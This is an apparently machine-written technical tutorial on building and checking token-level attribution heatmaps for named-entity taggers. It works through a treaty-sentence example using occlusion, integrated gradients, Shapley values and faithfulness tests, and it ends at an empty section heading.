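# Designing and reading token heatmaps for sequence-labelling models

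## What a token heatmap shows

A token heatmap is a display of a text in which the shade behind each word shows how much that word contributed to one output of a language-processing model. The output may be a verdict on the whole text, such as "this review is positive". It may also be the label of a single word, if the model does sequence labelling, which means giving a label to every token of a text. (A token is the unit that the model processes, either a whole word or a piece of one.)

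In the sentence "Jordan signed the treaty in Amman", a model labels "Jordan" as a place, though it could also be a person, since many people have that name and people sign treaties. A heatmap for this label would show which words moved the model towards "place" and which, if any, moved it towards "person".

### One label for every token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define sequence labelling by the shape of its output: one label for each input word, so that the labels form a sequence as long as the text. Named entity recognition is one such task. The model has to find the proper names in a text and sort them into types, typically persons, organisations and locations. Spelling alone won't settle the type. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples "Washington" is a man born into slavery, a team two games to one up, a city where Blair arrives, and a state that passes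 a seatbelt law. The seatbelt case is the closest to the treaty sentence, because there too a place does something that a person might do. (Some label sets keep a separate type for countries and states. The treaty example uses LOC for any place and PER for any person.)

Names often contain several words, so the labels also have to mark where a name begins and ends. Ramshaw and Marcus, in *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning* (1995), solved this for noun phrases by encoding the boundaries in the tags of individual words. In the version textbooks now teach, B marks the first token of a span (a run of neighbouring tokens that the model labels as one unit), I marks the other tokens in the span, and O marks tokens outside any span. In the treaty sentence, "Jordan" gets B-LOC, the four words in the middle get O, and "Amman" gets B-LOC. "Michael Jordan" would get B-PER followed by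 I-PER. With n types of name there are 2n + 1 possible labels, so a model with four types has nine.

An explanation of a label can go wrong if it assumes the wrong variant of the labelling scheme. *Representing Text Chunks* (Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra) compares several variants, and in the oldest, B appears only where a span directly follows another. In "Hong Kong Monday", "Monday" takes a B because a new noun phrase starts right after the previous one, while "Hong" takes an I. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder) uses the same convention for a collection of news stories that became a standard training set for entity recognition. A tagger trained on those stories will normally label "Jordan" I-LOC, so explaining its preference for B-LOC would mean explaining a label it almost never uses.

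Word pieces, which are tokens that are only part of a word, add another complication. A model might split "Amman" into "Am" and "##man", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. *Fast tokenizers' special powers*, a lesson from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library, gives a real example. The software splits "Sylvain" into "S", "##yl", "##va" and "##in", and the tagger gives each piece its own label and probability. All four labels agree in this case, but they could differ. Hugging Face's guide to training such models, *Token classification*, tells developers to attach the correct label only to the first piece of each word and ignore the rest during training. A heatmap for the label of "##man" could therefore explain an output that training never directly corrected.

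### From a label to a score for each word

A tagger doesn't produce labels directly. For every token it computes one raw score per possible label, converts these into probabilities and picks the highest. In the lesson's example sentence, nineteen tokens and nine labels make 171 raw scores. An attribution method needs one number to account for, and that number is the target score. For "Jordan" a sensible choice is the margin of one label over its rival:

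target score = s(Jordan, B-LOC) − s(Jordan, B-PER)

Here s is the model's raw score. If the model gives 4.1 to B-LOC and 2.6 to B-PER, the target score is the difference, 1.5. Other models need other targets. For example, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), which studies language models that write text, uses the log-probability of the whole output.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* computes the number from the probabilities of the successive output tokens and leaves open which attribution method then divides it among the input words.

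An attribution score, also called saliency or salience, is the number that such a method gives an input token for its contribution to the target score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the scores as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each of the n input tokens. Methods compute these scores in different ways, for instance by deleting words and observing the output, or by following gradients through the model. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, describe a common causal reading, in which changing a high-scoring token should alter the model's behaviour more than changing a low-scoring one. When the target is a margin, a positive score means that the word favours the place, and a negative score means that it favours the person.

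A token heatmap shows a separate score for each position in the text, even when a word is repeated. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports separate scores for two occurrences of the same name in one prompt, and a sentence that contained "Jordan" twice would also need a score for each occurrence. A single word may also have several scores if it is split into pieces. In *DePass* (2025), a language model has to continue "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", and the piece "Catal" receives 6.16 while "onia" receives 1.27. The heatmap's designer has to decide how to merge these scores before shading the whole word.

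An ordinary heatmap, with one number per word, also cannot show how a pair of words works together. For example, "Amman" may favour the country only because "treaty" is in the same sentence. Sun makes this point about fact-checking, where the match between a name in the claim and the same name in the evidence may be what matters, and describes methods that score pairs of tokens or pairs of spans instead.

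### Heatmap, label highlight and confidence shading

Coloured words on a screen can mean quite different things. The table shows three displays of the treaty sentence, with invented numbers.

| Display | Jordan | signed | the | treaty | in | Amman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label highlight: what the model labelled | LOC | – | – | – | – | LOC |
| Confidence shading: probability of the chosen label | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
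| Token heatmap: contribution to LOC over PER for "Jordan" | +0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +1.2 |

A label highlight colours "Jordan" and "Amman" because the model labelled them as places. The entity visualizer in spaCy, a language-processing library, produces this kind of display, marking each name in a text and printing its type beside it. The colour doesn't show why the model chose that label. The terms are easy to confuse because Sun uses "highlight explanations" for displays of what influenced a model.

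Confidence shading colours each word by the probability of its label. In the table, "Jordan" would look paler than "Amman", which would show that its label had a lower probability, but not what made the choice between country and person uncertain. These probabilities come straight from the model and need no attribution method. For a name of several tokens, the designer has to choose which probability to show. Hugging Face's software can use the mean of the tokens' probabilities, the highest one or that of the first token, and each option may produce a different shade. It also calls these probabilities "scores", so it is easy to put them into a heatmap by mistake.

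The heatmap row explains only the label for "Jordan". "Amman" is dark because it contributed most to labelling "Jordan" as a place, regardless of the label "Amman" itself received. "Signed" has a negative score, which means it favoured labelling "Jordan" as a person. The invented scores add up to the margin of 1.5, although not every attribution method guarantees this. If the reader clicks on "Amman" to see why the model labelled that word as it did, all six shades have to change. A model that labels a whole review needs only one heatmap to explain its prediction, but a tagger needs one for each token because it labels every token.

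In an example from Hugging Face's guide, a small tagger mislabels the name of a basketball team, the Golden State Warriors. It labels "golden" and "state" as a location, with probabilities of 0.43 and 0.36, and "warriors" as a group, with a probability of 0.31. A label highlight would show a location next to a group instead of one team name. Confidence shading would show all three words pale, a sign that the labels may be wrong. Only a heatmap could show whether "basketball" and "team", later in the sentence, affected the label of "golden".

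A heatmap also doesn't show which training examples influenced a label. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding those examples and reports a similar mistake with football clubs. Annotators of the standard news collection tended to mark the city in a club's name as a location, and taggers then repeated the error on new text. A heatmap of a sentence about Manchester United could show that "Manchester" pulled its own label towards LOC, but it would not show the mislabelled training examples that caused this.

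### Where text heatmaps came from

Researchers began applying the main heatmap techniques to text around 2016. Gradient displays shade a word by how strongly a small change in its numerical representation would change the output. They came from work on images, and Li and colleagues applied them to sentences in 2016. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which also began with images, passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, until each input has a share. Arras and colleagues used it to colour the words of newsgroup documents. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, removes words at random and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. Much of this early work explained models that gave one label to a whole text.

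By 2025, researchers were applying token attribution to language models that write text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) scores parts of a supplied context, and the model's generated thoughts, by their influence on what the model writes next. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores into sentence scores, which suits long reasoning better than shading every word. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) covers models that take both images and text, and counts both direct influence and influence that passes through intermediate reasoning tokens. Older methods are still in use, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* compares its scores with those of two descendants of layer-wise relevance propagation.

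In 2022 Jain and colleagues wrote that comparatively little work had been done on interpreting taggers. Much of what we can say about tagger heatmaps therefore rests on evidence from other kinds of model, which we assume also applies to taggers. That assumption seems safest for the basic definition of a score and riskier for anything that depends on the model making a single prediction per text.

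### Faithful, plausible and correctly read

A heatmap is plausible if it agrees with what a person would consider important. For example, most people would find a heatmap for "Jordan" plausible if it shaded "treaty" and "Amman" darkly, because states sign treaties and Amman is the capital of Jordan. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the heatmap's scores with the words that human annotators have marked.

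None of this establishes that the model used those words. "Jordan" may have appeared as a country so often in the training data that the model would have predicted LOC in nearly any sentence. In that case a heatmap with a dark "Amman" lacks faithfulness, which Sun defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. Conversely, if a tagger relied on the full stop after "Amman", a faithful heatmap would shade the full stop, even though that would look absurd. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, for example by removing the dark words to see whether the model's confidence drops.

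A heatmap's faithfulness to the model can conflict with how sensible it looks to people. Sun compared several forms of highlight explanation on reasoning tasks, not on taggers, and found a tension between faithfulness and agreement with human annotations, especially for explanations made of paired spans. Design choices can create the same tension. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* excludes punctuation and formatting marks from attribution to reduce noise. That probably makes the scores look more sensible, but the heatmap then can't show when a tagger relied on a full stop.

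*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that pairs an attribution heatmap for a language model with a machine-written explanation, then checks the explanation's claims. One check confirms that the tokens the explanation calls important have scores above 0.16. This tests whether the explanation matches the heatmap, but not whether the heatmap matches the model. Another check accepts a claim about the tokens' role because the justification is "plausible", given that the tokens contribute to grammar and coherence. A reader who sees "verified" beside such a claim could easily mistake it for evidence about the model.

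Readers can misjudge even a perfectly faithful heatmap. Schuff and colleagues treat this problem separately from faithfulness. They measure a word's perceived importance by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important the word was to the model. Their participants judged heatmaps for whole-sentence tasks, and irrelevant features such as word length shifted the ratings. If the same happens with taggers, readers could think "Jordan" and "in" differed in importance even when both words had the same shade.

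## Choosing the prediction to explain and computing the scores

Unlike a text classifier, a tagger has a separate heatmap for each label it predicts, so the developer first has to choose which token's label to explain. The treaty sentence has seven tokens because "Amman" is split into two pieces. Each token has nine possible labels, so the developer can choose from 63 raw scores, or from 252 margins between two labels of the same token.

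Most attribution methods were developed for tasks with a single prediction. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that these methods require too much computation or are poorly suited to entity recognition, where every token is a separate prediction. Its framework covers models that process a document's text, layout and image together.

### Targets for a single token

One possible target is the probability of the chosen label:

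target score = p(Jordan, B-LOC) = exp(s(Jordan, B-LOC)) / Σ exp(s(Jordan, y))

The sum runs over all nine labels y. This target helps explain why the model considered B-LOC likely compared with the other labels. However, a word can raise the probability by lowering the score of any of the other eight labels, and the heatmap won't show which one. Probabilities also change less as they approach 1, so evidence that looks strong in one sentence can look negligible in another where the model is nearly certain. If the raw score for B-LOC falls by 0.7 and the others stay the same, a probability of 0.50 drops to 0.33, but a probability of 0.99 only drops to 0.98.

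*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, uses raw scores by default because converting them to probabilities makes each class's value depend on the scores of the others. But a raw score on its own doesn't show whether a word favours one class over another. If "signed" raises the scores of B-LOC and B-PER by the same amount, a heatmap of the B-LOC score would show "signed" as supporting the place label, although it did nothing to decide between place and person.

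The margin between two labels, the target in the first treaty example, avoids this, because anything that raises both labels equally cancels out. It also equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

s(Jordan, B-LOC) − s(Jordan, B-PER) = log [p(Jordan, B-LOC) / p(Jordan, B-PER)]

This target suits the question "why a place and not a person?" From here on, the treaty sentence uses new invented numbers, with a margin of 1.2 instead of 1.5. Since e^1.2 is about 3.3, the model gives the place label about 3.3 times the probability of the person label. The rival should normally be the label with the second-highest score. If the developer knows that the prediction is wrong, the correct label is a better rival, because the heatmap then shows which words favoured the predicted label over the correct one.

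Some taggers use the IOBES scheme, which adds E for the last token of a span and S for a span of one token. In that scheme "Jordan" would be S-LOC, and the margin would compare S-LOC with S-PER.

If a tagger learned only from the first piece of each word, the sensible prediction to explain for "Amman" is the label it gives "Am". Jain and colleagues avoided choosing between pieces by averaging the vectors of each word's pieces before the layer that assigns labels, so their tagger produced one set of scores per word.

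### Targets for a name of several words

For "Michael Jordan", the developer may want to explain the whole name and not one of its tokens. The target can then be a sum of log-probabilities:

target score = log p(Michael, B-PER) + log p(Jordan, I-PER)

If the tagger labels each token separately, the sum of the two labels' log-probabilities is the log of their joint probability. It covers both the name's type and its extent. The sum responds most to the token whose label has the lower probability. For example, a word that raises one probability from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 0.47 to the sum, while a word that raises the other from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 0.05.

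For the three attribution methods described below, the heatmap for a sum of model outputs equals the sum of their individual heatmaps. A developer can therefore compute one map per token, then add the maps for the tokens in a name. The separate maps are worth examining first, because a word that supports B-PER for "Michael" and opposes I-PER for "Jordan" can score near zero in the total.

Models that pick an answer out of a passage pose a similar problem. They score each token once as the start of the answer and once as its end, so an attribution method also produces two scores per input token. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) used only the start scores. They briefly tried averaging the two scores, using occlusion on 100 comparison questions, and the tokens ranked in a very similar order.

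That is weak evidence for ignoring the end of a span, because it comes from one method and one kind of question and concerns the order of the scores, not their size. A tagger's mistake may also be at the end of a name. For the Golden State Warriors, a heatmap for "golden" would explain why the tagger mistakenly began a location, but the heatmap for "warriors" is needed to explain why it split the name.

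### When neighbouring labels depend on each other

Many taggers end in a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that scores whole sequences of labels. Jain and colleagues give the score of a label sequence y for a text x, which in simpler notation is:

s(y, x) = Σ [e(t, y_t) + T(y_{t−1}, y_t)]

Here e(t, y_t) is the score of label y_t at position t, and T is a learned score for one label following another. T can make I-PER after B-LOC almost impossible. The probability of a label sequence y is exp(s(y, x)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(s(y', x)) over every possible label sequence y'. Seven tokens with nine possible labels each allow 4,782,969 sequences.

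The CRF offers several targets:

- The log-probability of the whole path, s(y, x) − log Z(x), is the target for explaining the complete labelling of the sentence. It counts every label, so the O on "in" contributes to the target as well as the label of "Jordan".
- The marginal probability of B-LOC at "Jordan" adds up the probabilities of all sequences that have B-LOC in that position. It is the target for explaining this label whatever labels the neighbours have. A standard procedure, the forward-backward algorithm, computes it without listing the sequences.
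- The conditional probability of B-LOC holds the neighbours' labels fixed. Jain and colleagues used this for the segments whose predictions they traced back to training data.

The conditional version is easy to compute, but its occlusion heatmap doesn't show the CRF's effect. With the neighbours fixed, the margin between B-LOC and B-PER is a difference in e plus some differences in T. Masking a word can change e but never T, which is the same for every text, so the heatmap is identical to one made from the token scores alone.

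The marginal can produce a different map because it includes the effect of one label on the next. In "Michael Jordan", the word "Michael" makes B-PER likely in the first position, and T then makes I-PER more likely in the second. The marginal is therefore the better choice for a developer who suspects that a mistake spread from a neighbouring label.

### EXSEQREG, a method built for taggers

Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli (2020) adapted LIME to sequence-labelling models in *EXSEQREG*. They point out that an earlier LIME-based method for entity recognition explained each token's tag separately, although the tags within a name depend on one another. They instead explain each prediction over a region, which is a list of the positions that belong to that prediction. A region is a name in entity recognition and the whole sentence in sentiment classification.

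The method first turns the tagger's output into a choice among entity types. One of the examples is a Turkish stadium name of four words. Three entity types in the IOBES scheme give 13 possible tags per word, and so 13^4 = 28,561 tag sequences for the name. The method keeps only the sequences that label the region as a single unit, such as B-LOC, I-LOC, I-LOC, E-LOC. It adds up the token scores along each of these and converts the totals into probabilities for the types:

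P(k) = exp(score(k)) / Σ exp(score(k'))

The next step is to remove features, which in this study are grammatical tags that the model receives for each word, such as "singular" or "genitive case", rather than the words themselves. For each feature in the region, the method makes a copy of the sentence without that feature, runs the tagger on it and records the change in P(k). A region with m features needs m + 1 runs, including one on the original sentence.

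Finally, the method fits a linear model to these changes. Each copy becomes a row of a matrix C, with 1 for a feature that is present, −1 for a feature that the method removed and 0 for a feature that was never there. LIME would write 0 in both of the last two cases. The importance values e minimise

‖ΔP − C e‖² + ‖e‖²

where ΔP lists the changes in probability and the second term keeps the values small. This is ridge regression.

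Güngör and colleagues illustrate the method with two features, "non-emotional" and "emotional", and the label "positive". Removing "non-emotional" raises the label's probability by 0.3, and removing "emotional" lowers it by 0.1. The rows of C are (−1, 1), (1, −1) and, for the original sentence, (1, 1). The solution is −0.08 for "non-emotional" and 0.08 for "emotional". Without the penalty, they would be −0.10 and 0.10.

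The regression does less than one might expect. If the method removes each feature exactly once, the equations for a region with any number of features reduce to

e_i = c − 0.4 × ΔP_i

where c is the same for every feature in the region. The features therefore come out in the same order as they would from simply comparing the changes in probability. The constant can also mislead. Add a third feature to the example, one whose removal changes nothing, and it gets a value of 0.04. In a heatmap, it would have a visible tint without having had any effect.

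#### The named entity case study

Güngör and colleagues tested the method on taggers for Turkish and Finnish, two languages that express a lot of grammar through word endings. The Turkish data had 22,364 regions, three entity types and 181 grammatical tags. The Finnish data had 25,578 regions, ten entity types and 89 tags. The researchers averaged the importance values over all regions of each entity type, standardised them and ranked the tags.

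Many of the rankings make linguistic sense. The seven highest tags for Finnish locations include five cases connected with place, led by the inessive, whose ending turns "China" into "in China". In Turkish, the proper-noun tag ranked first for all three entity types. A possessive ending that is common in the names of organisations and places, but never occurs on names of people, ranked 4th for organisations, 2nd for locations and 169th for people.

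A comparison with rules that linguists had written for a Finnish tagger gave mixed results. For locations, all seven tags that the method rated important appeared in the rules, but it missed five other tags that the rules used. Across the five most frequent types, only 45% of the tags it rated important appeared in the rules, and it found 42% of the tags in the rules. For expressions of time, only 12.5% of the tags it rated important appeared in the rules. Low agreement doesn't necessarily count against the method, since a neural tagger may have learned cues that no linguist wrote down.

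One tag in the Turkish results seems to rank as important only because of a side effect of removing it. This rare tag, "Almost", hardly ever belongs to the correct analysis of a word, yet it ranked 6th for organisations and 4th for locations. The model receives several competing analyses of each word. Güngör and colleagues suggest that deleting "Almost" from a wrong analysis makes the tagger more likely to select that analysis, which then lowers the probability of the entity type.

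In the last test, Güngör and colleagues deleted one tag at a time from the Finnish data and trained a new tagger each time. They expected deleting either of the two top-ranked tags for locations to hurt more than deleting any of eight middling ones. Instead, taggers trained without a middling tag did slightly worse on average, by 1.3 points of F-measure (a combined measure of precision and recall) in the comparison with one top tag and 1.1 points with the other. They suspect that other tags that occur together with the top ones made up for the loss. The test is also a weak check on an explanation, because the importance values describe the original tagger, and a retrained one can learn to rely on something else.

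EXSEQREG's main limitation for token heatmaps is that it scores only features inside the name, so it could not show that "treaty" supported the label of "Jordan". Güngör and colleagues leave scoring the surrounding words to future work. A developer can still use the first step, which gives a name one probability per entity type, and then mask words anywhere in the sentence.

### Occlusion

Occlusion hides one token at a time and measures the effect on the target score. First run the tagger on the full sentence and record the target, F(x). Then replace token i with a neutral stand-in, called the baseline, run the tagger again and subtract:

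a_i = F(x) − F(x with token i replaced)

The table does this for every token of the treaty sentence, with a mask token as the baseline. All the numbers are invented.

| Masked token | Margin that remains | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| signed | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| the | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| treaty | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| in | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Am | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| ##man | 0.8 | 0.4 |

"Treaty" has the highest score, because the margin falls from 1.2 to 0.3 without it. Without "signed" the margin rises to 1.7, so "signed" favoured reading "Jordan" as a person. Removing "The" leaves the margin unchanged. "Am" and "##man" have separate scores until the shading step, which merges them.

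The scores add up to 2.0, although the margin is only 1.2. This can happen when two words support the place label mainly in combination, because masking either one removes the combined effect and both get credit for it. Conversely, if a sentence has two equally good clues and either is enough, masking one changes little, and both can score near zero.

A developer could delete words instead of masking them with a text classifier, but this works badly for taggers. Deleting "Jordan" also deletes the label that the heatmap is supposed to explain, and deleting an earlier word shifts the position of every later one, so the software may read the wrong token's score.

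### Integrated gradients

The gradient shows how small changes in a token's vector would affect the target score, which isn't the same as the token's contribution. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the gradient a measure of sensitivity and reserves "saliency" for methods that also take the input into account, such as integrated gradients.

Gradients can also vanish when a model gives its prediction a very high probability. For example, a function's output might equal its input z up to z = 1 and stay at 1 after that. At z = 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input is irrelevant, even though the output would be 0 without it. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the real input, then multiplying by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other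 half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the amount the input added to the output.

For a sentence, the developer chooses baseline vectors b, for example those of a row of mask tokens, and divides the straight line from b to the real vectors x into m steps. The tagger computes the gradient of the margin at each step. The score of token i is then

a_i = Σ_d (x_id − b_id) × (average over the m steps of ∂F/∂x_id)

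where d runs over the numbers in the token's vector. With enough steps, the scores of all tokens add up to F(x) − F(b). If the row of masks had a margin of 0.1, the scores for "Jordan" would add up to about 1.1.

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) notes that the method first produces one value for each number in the vector. A heatmap needs one value per token, so the values are summed over d. Some researchers use the vector's length instead. Ray Choudhury and colleagues chose the length after comparing random groups of tokens, which ought to have similar average scores. They found significant differences between the groups in 5.2% to 7.3% of cases with the length, against 11.3% to 28.9% with the two alternatives they tried. But a length can't be negative, so it would make "signed" appear to support the place label when it is evidence against it. For a margin between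 two labels, the sum, unlike the length, shows which label a token supports.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the tokens and the payoff is the target score. Imagine a sentence of masks in which the tokens appear one by one, in random order. Each time a token appears, the target score changes. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

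φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)]

S is a set of tokens that are already visible, |S| is its size, and the sum covers every set that doesn't contain token i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before token i.

A version with only two players, "Jordan" and "treaty", shows the difference from occlusion. The other five tokens of the treaty sentence stay visible. The margin is 1.2 with both words, 0.4 without "Jordan", 0.3 without "treaty" and 0.2 without either, which is another invented number. Adding "Jordan" first raises the margin from 0.2 to 0.3, and adding it second raises the margin from 0.4 to 1.2. Its value is the average of those increases, 0.1 and 0.8, which is 0.45. The same calculation gives "treaty" 0.55. The two values sum to 1.0, the amount that the two words together add to the margin. Occlusion gave them 0.8 and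 0.9, a total of 1.7, because it counted their joint effect twice.

An exact calculation needs the target score for every set of visible tokens. This takes 2^n runs of the model for n tokens, or 128 for seven tokens and over a billion for thirty. Practical software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets. SHAP is the best-known family of such estimates, though *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* calls it "rigorous but slow" and uses LIME instead, with 500 random maskings per explanation. Methods like LIME have to fit a new linear model for every text, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* points out.

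### What to put in place of a word

All three methods compare the real sentence with one that has something missing, so every score depends on how the missing part is represented. Ray Choudhury and colleagues used the mask token for both occlusion and integrated gradients. Sun used the padding token, which normally fills the unused space after a short text.

A replacement can make the input unlike anything the model saw in training. The output may then change because the text looks strange, not because a clue is gone. Saifullah and colleagues compare candidate baselines before computing any scores. They replace 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the input at random with each candidate, repeat this with three random seeds, and measure the model's performance.

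The baseline's effect is easiest to see in the score of the labelled word itself. If "Peter" replaced "Jordan", the margin would probably shift towards the person label, so "Jordan" would get a high score as evidence for a place. If "France" replaced it, the margin might well increase, and "Jordan" would get a negative score. A mask token is a reasonable default for a tagger whose underlying model learned to fill in masked words. The caption should name the baseline used.

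### Costs, tools and the choice of method

Comparisons of how much computation explanation methods need usually assume one prediction per text. According to Poché and colleagues, a typical explanation takes 10 to 100 runs of the model for masking methods and 5 to 20 gradient computations for gradient methods. A tagger scores all its tokens in a single run, so a developer who masks "treaty" and records the whole output can see the effect on every label in the sentence. But a gradient computation normally covers only one target score. The computation needed for the seven tokens of the treaty sentence is as follows.

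| Method | Heatmap for one label | Heatmaps for all seven labels |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 8 model runs | 8 model runs |
| Integrated gradients, 25 steps | 25 gradient computations | 175 gradient computations |
| Exact Shapley values | 128 model runs | 128 model runs |

Occlusion therefore suits an interface where readers click on any word to see its heatmap. Integrated gradients can still take less computation when someone wants to explain only a few names in a long document.

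Ready-made tools mostly cover other tasks. Interpreto's attribution module accepts models that classify whole texts and models that generate text. Poché and colleagues compare it with Captum, Ferret, Inseq and SHAP on those two tasks, and don't list token classification. For generated text, Interpreto's display lets the user select an output word and see the scores behind it, and a tagger's heatmap should have the same feature. Saifullah and colleagues' library, torchxai, has versions of the attribution methods that handle several targets at once. The other option is to write a small wrapper function that runs the tagger and returns only the margin for "Jordan", so that general attribution software can treat the tagger as a single-output model.

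The methods can disagree substantially. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested them on natural text and on artificial sequences of commas and full stops. The method whose explanations differed most from the others was also the most biased towards particular positions or tokens. Ray Choudhury and colleagues measured how often a model that passed a test of its reasoning also had high scores on the words that mattered, such as "earlier" in a question comparing dates. On comparison questions, the choice of method reversed whether the smallest or the largest model appeared to rely more on the right words. With integrated gradients, the smallest model did best, at 86%, and the largest reached 34%. With occlusion, the smallest reached 16% and the largest 67%.

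In the comparison most relevant to taggers, Saifullah and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight datasets and four models, across three tasks that included entity recognition. They found occlusion the most faithful and interpretable overall. Their models also used page layout and sometimes images, so the result may not fully apply to plain text. Occlusion is still a sensible first choice, given this result and the little computation it needs to explain many labels, as long as the developer then checks whether the scores reflect the model's behaviour.

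### The labelled word's own score

In the example, "Jordan" has a score of 0.8 for its own label, almost as much as "treaty". In a real tagger, the word's own score may be far higher than any other, because the model computes each label from the vector at that word's position. If "Jordan" scored 4.5, the other scores stayed the same and the darkest shade stood for the highest score, "treaty" would get only a fifth of the full shade and the rest of the sentence would look almost blank. A reader would conclude that the context hardly mattered, even though the context would affect the margin as much as before.

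Dark shading on the labelled word may correctly show that the tagger has learned to treat "Jordan" as a country in almost any sentence, and a developer looking for such patterns needs to see it. For a reader who wants to know which other words in the sentence led to the label, the display can give the labelled word's score as a number and use the full range of shades for the other words.

The developer can also measure the effect of the context alone. With "Jordan" masked, the margin is still 0.4, so the remaining words favour a place. Masking "treaty" as well lowers the margin to 0.2. "Treaty" therefore contributes 0.2 when the name is hidden and 0.9 when it is visible, so most of its effect depends on the model seeing the two words together. The two calculations explain different target scores, so the developer should note in the caption when a heatmap was made with the name masked.

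## Checking that the scores describe the model

Heatmaps of the same prediction can disagree even when each looks sensible. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four heatmaps of one classifier's prediction for a film review. One gradient method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, LIME and another gradient method give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling score. A developer who suspects that the classifier links certain names to good reviews could find evidence for this in one heatmap and evidence against it in another.

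The methods disagree partly because they define importance differently, but a reader sees only the shades. The developer therefore needs to test the scores before showing them. Most evidence on such tests comes from models that label whole texts, classify images or answer questions, so the tests for taggers below are adaptations.

### Agreement with human labels

An early way to evaluate scores was to compare them with words that people had marked. In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, Rei and Søgaard (2018) trained networks to classify sentences, for example as certain or uncertain, using only sentence labels. They then used word scores to predict which words annotators had marked as the cause of a sentence's label, such as "possible" in an uncertain sentence. One set of scores came from attention, the weights with which a network combines words into a representation of the sentence, and another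 came from the same network's gradients.

| What annotators marked | Attention, F1 | Gradient, F1 | Attention, ranking | Gradient, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of uncertainty | 73.3 | 16.2 | 87.9 | 80.4 |
| Language learners' errors | 28.3 | 21.7 | 47.8 | 44.5 |
| Negative phrases in tweets | 19.2 | 16.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| Positive phrases in tweets | 30.5 | 27.9 | 56.5 | 53.9 |

Attention beat gradients in every comparison, but its 57-point lead in F1 on uncertainty detection mostly reflects the choice of cut-off. F1 requires a cut-off above which words count as marked. Attention had a natural one at 0.5, and extra training objectives pushed its weights towards a range that suited that cut-off. For gradients, Rei and Søgaard had to pick a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations. Mean average precision needs no cut-off because it measures only whether marked words score higher than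 unmarked ones, and on that measure the lead shrinks to 7.5 points.

Both measures compare the scores with people's annotations, so they measure plausibility and do not show whether the network used the words. Rei and Søgaard's simple count of how often words and short phrases occurred in uncertain sentences did not use the network, yet it reached 81.8 on the ranking measure, slightly better than the gradients. The comparison can also penalise a correct explanation. The network that detected positive tweets gave a high weight to "disappointing", probably because the word was good evidence that a tweet was not positive, but an annotator looking for positive phrases would never mark it.

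*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measured both agreement with annotators and faithfulness to the model on seven datasets. Attention scores agreed with annotators better than gradient or LIME scores did on five of them. But attention came last of the three on all seven in a faithfulness test that removed the highest-scored words.

### Masking the top words, or keeping only them

That test measures comprehensiveness, which is how far the prediction weakens without the words that the explanation ranks highest. Its counterpart, sufficiency, measures how far the prediction weakens when only those words remain. With F for the target score and k for the number of words:

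comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without the top k words)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(only the top k words)

A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues use the probability of the predicted class as F, but for a tagger F can be the margin instead. Because the choice of k is arbitrary, they average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. For a short sentence, the top one, two and three words make more sense.

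When measuring sufficiency for a tagger, the developer should also keep the labelled word visible, so that the test covers the context. If "Jordan" is masked along with everything else outside the top words, the model has to label a blank. Suppose the margin is 1.6 when only "Jordan", "treaty" and "Amman" remain. Sufficiency is then 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4. The value is negative because hiding "signed" removed evidence for the person label, so it doesn't mean that the explanation failed.

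Drops are hard to compare between sentences if the model depends on the text more in some than in others. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) divides comprehensiveness by the drop when every token is masked. This works less well for a margin. If the margin is still 0.1 when every token in the treaty sentence is masked, it has dropped by only 1.1. Masking just the words that favour the place can lower it by more.

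Both tests also ignore differences in score among the top words. Two heatmaps with the same top three words get the same result, even if one shades all three equally and the other shades one word much darker. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) addresses this by randomly hiding part of each token's vector, in proportion to the token's score. That seems to suit heatmaps better, since readers see degrees of shading rather than a list of selected words.

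### When two words cover for each other

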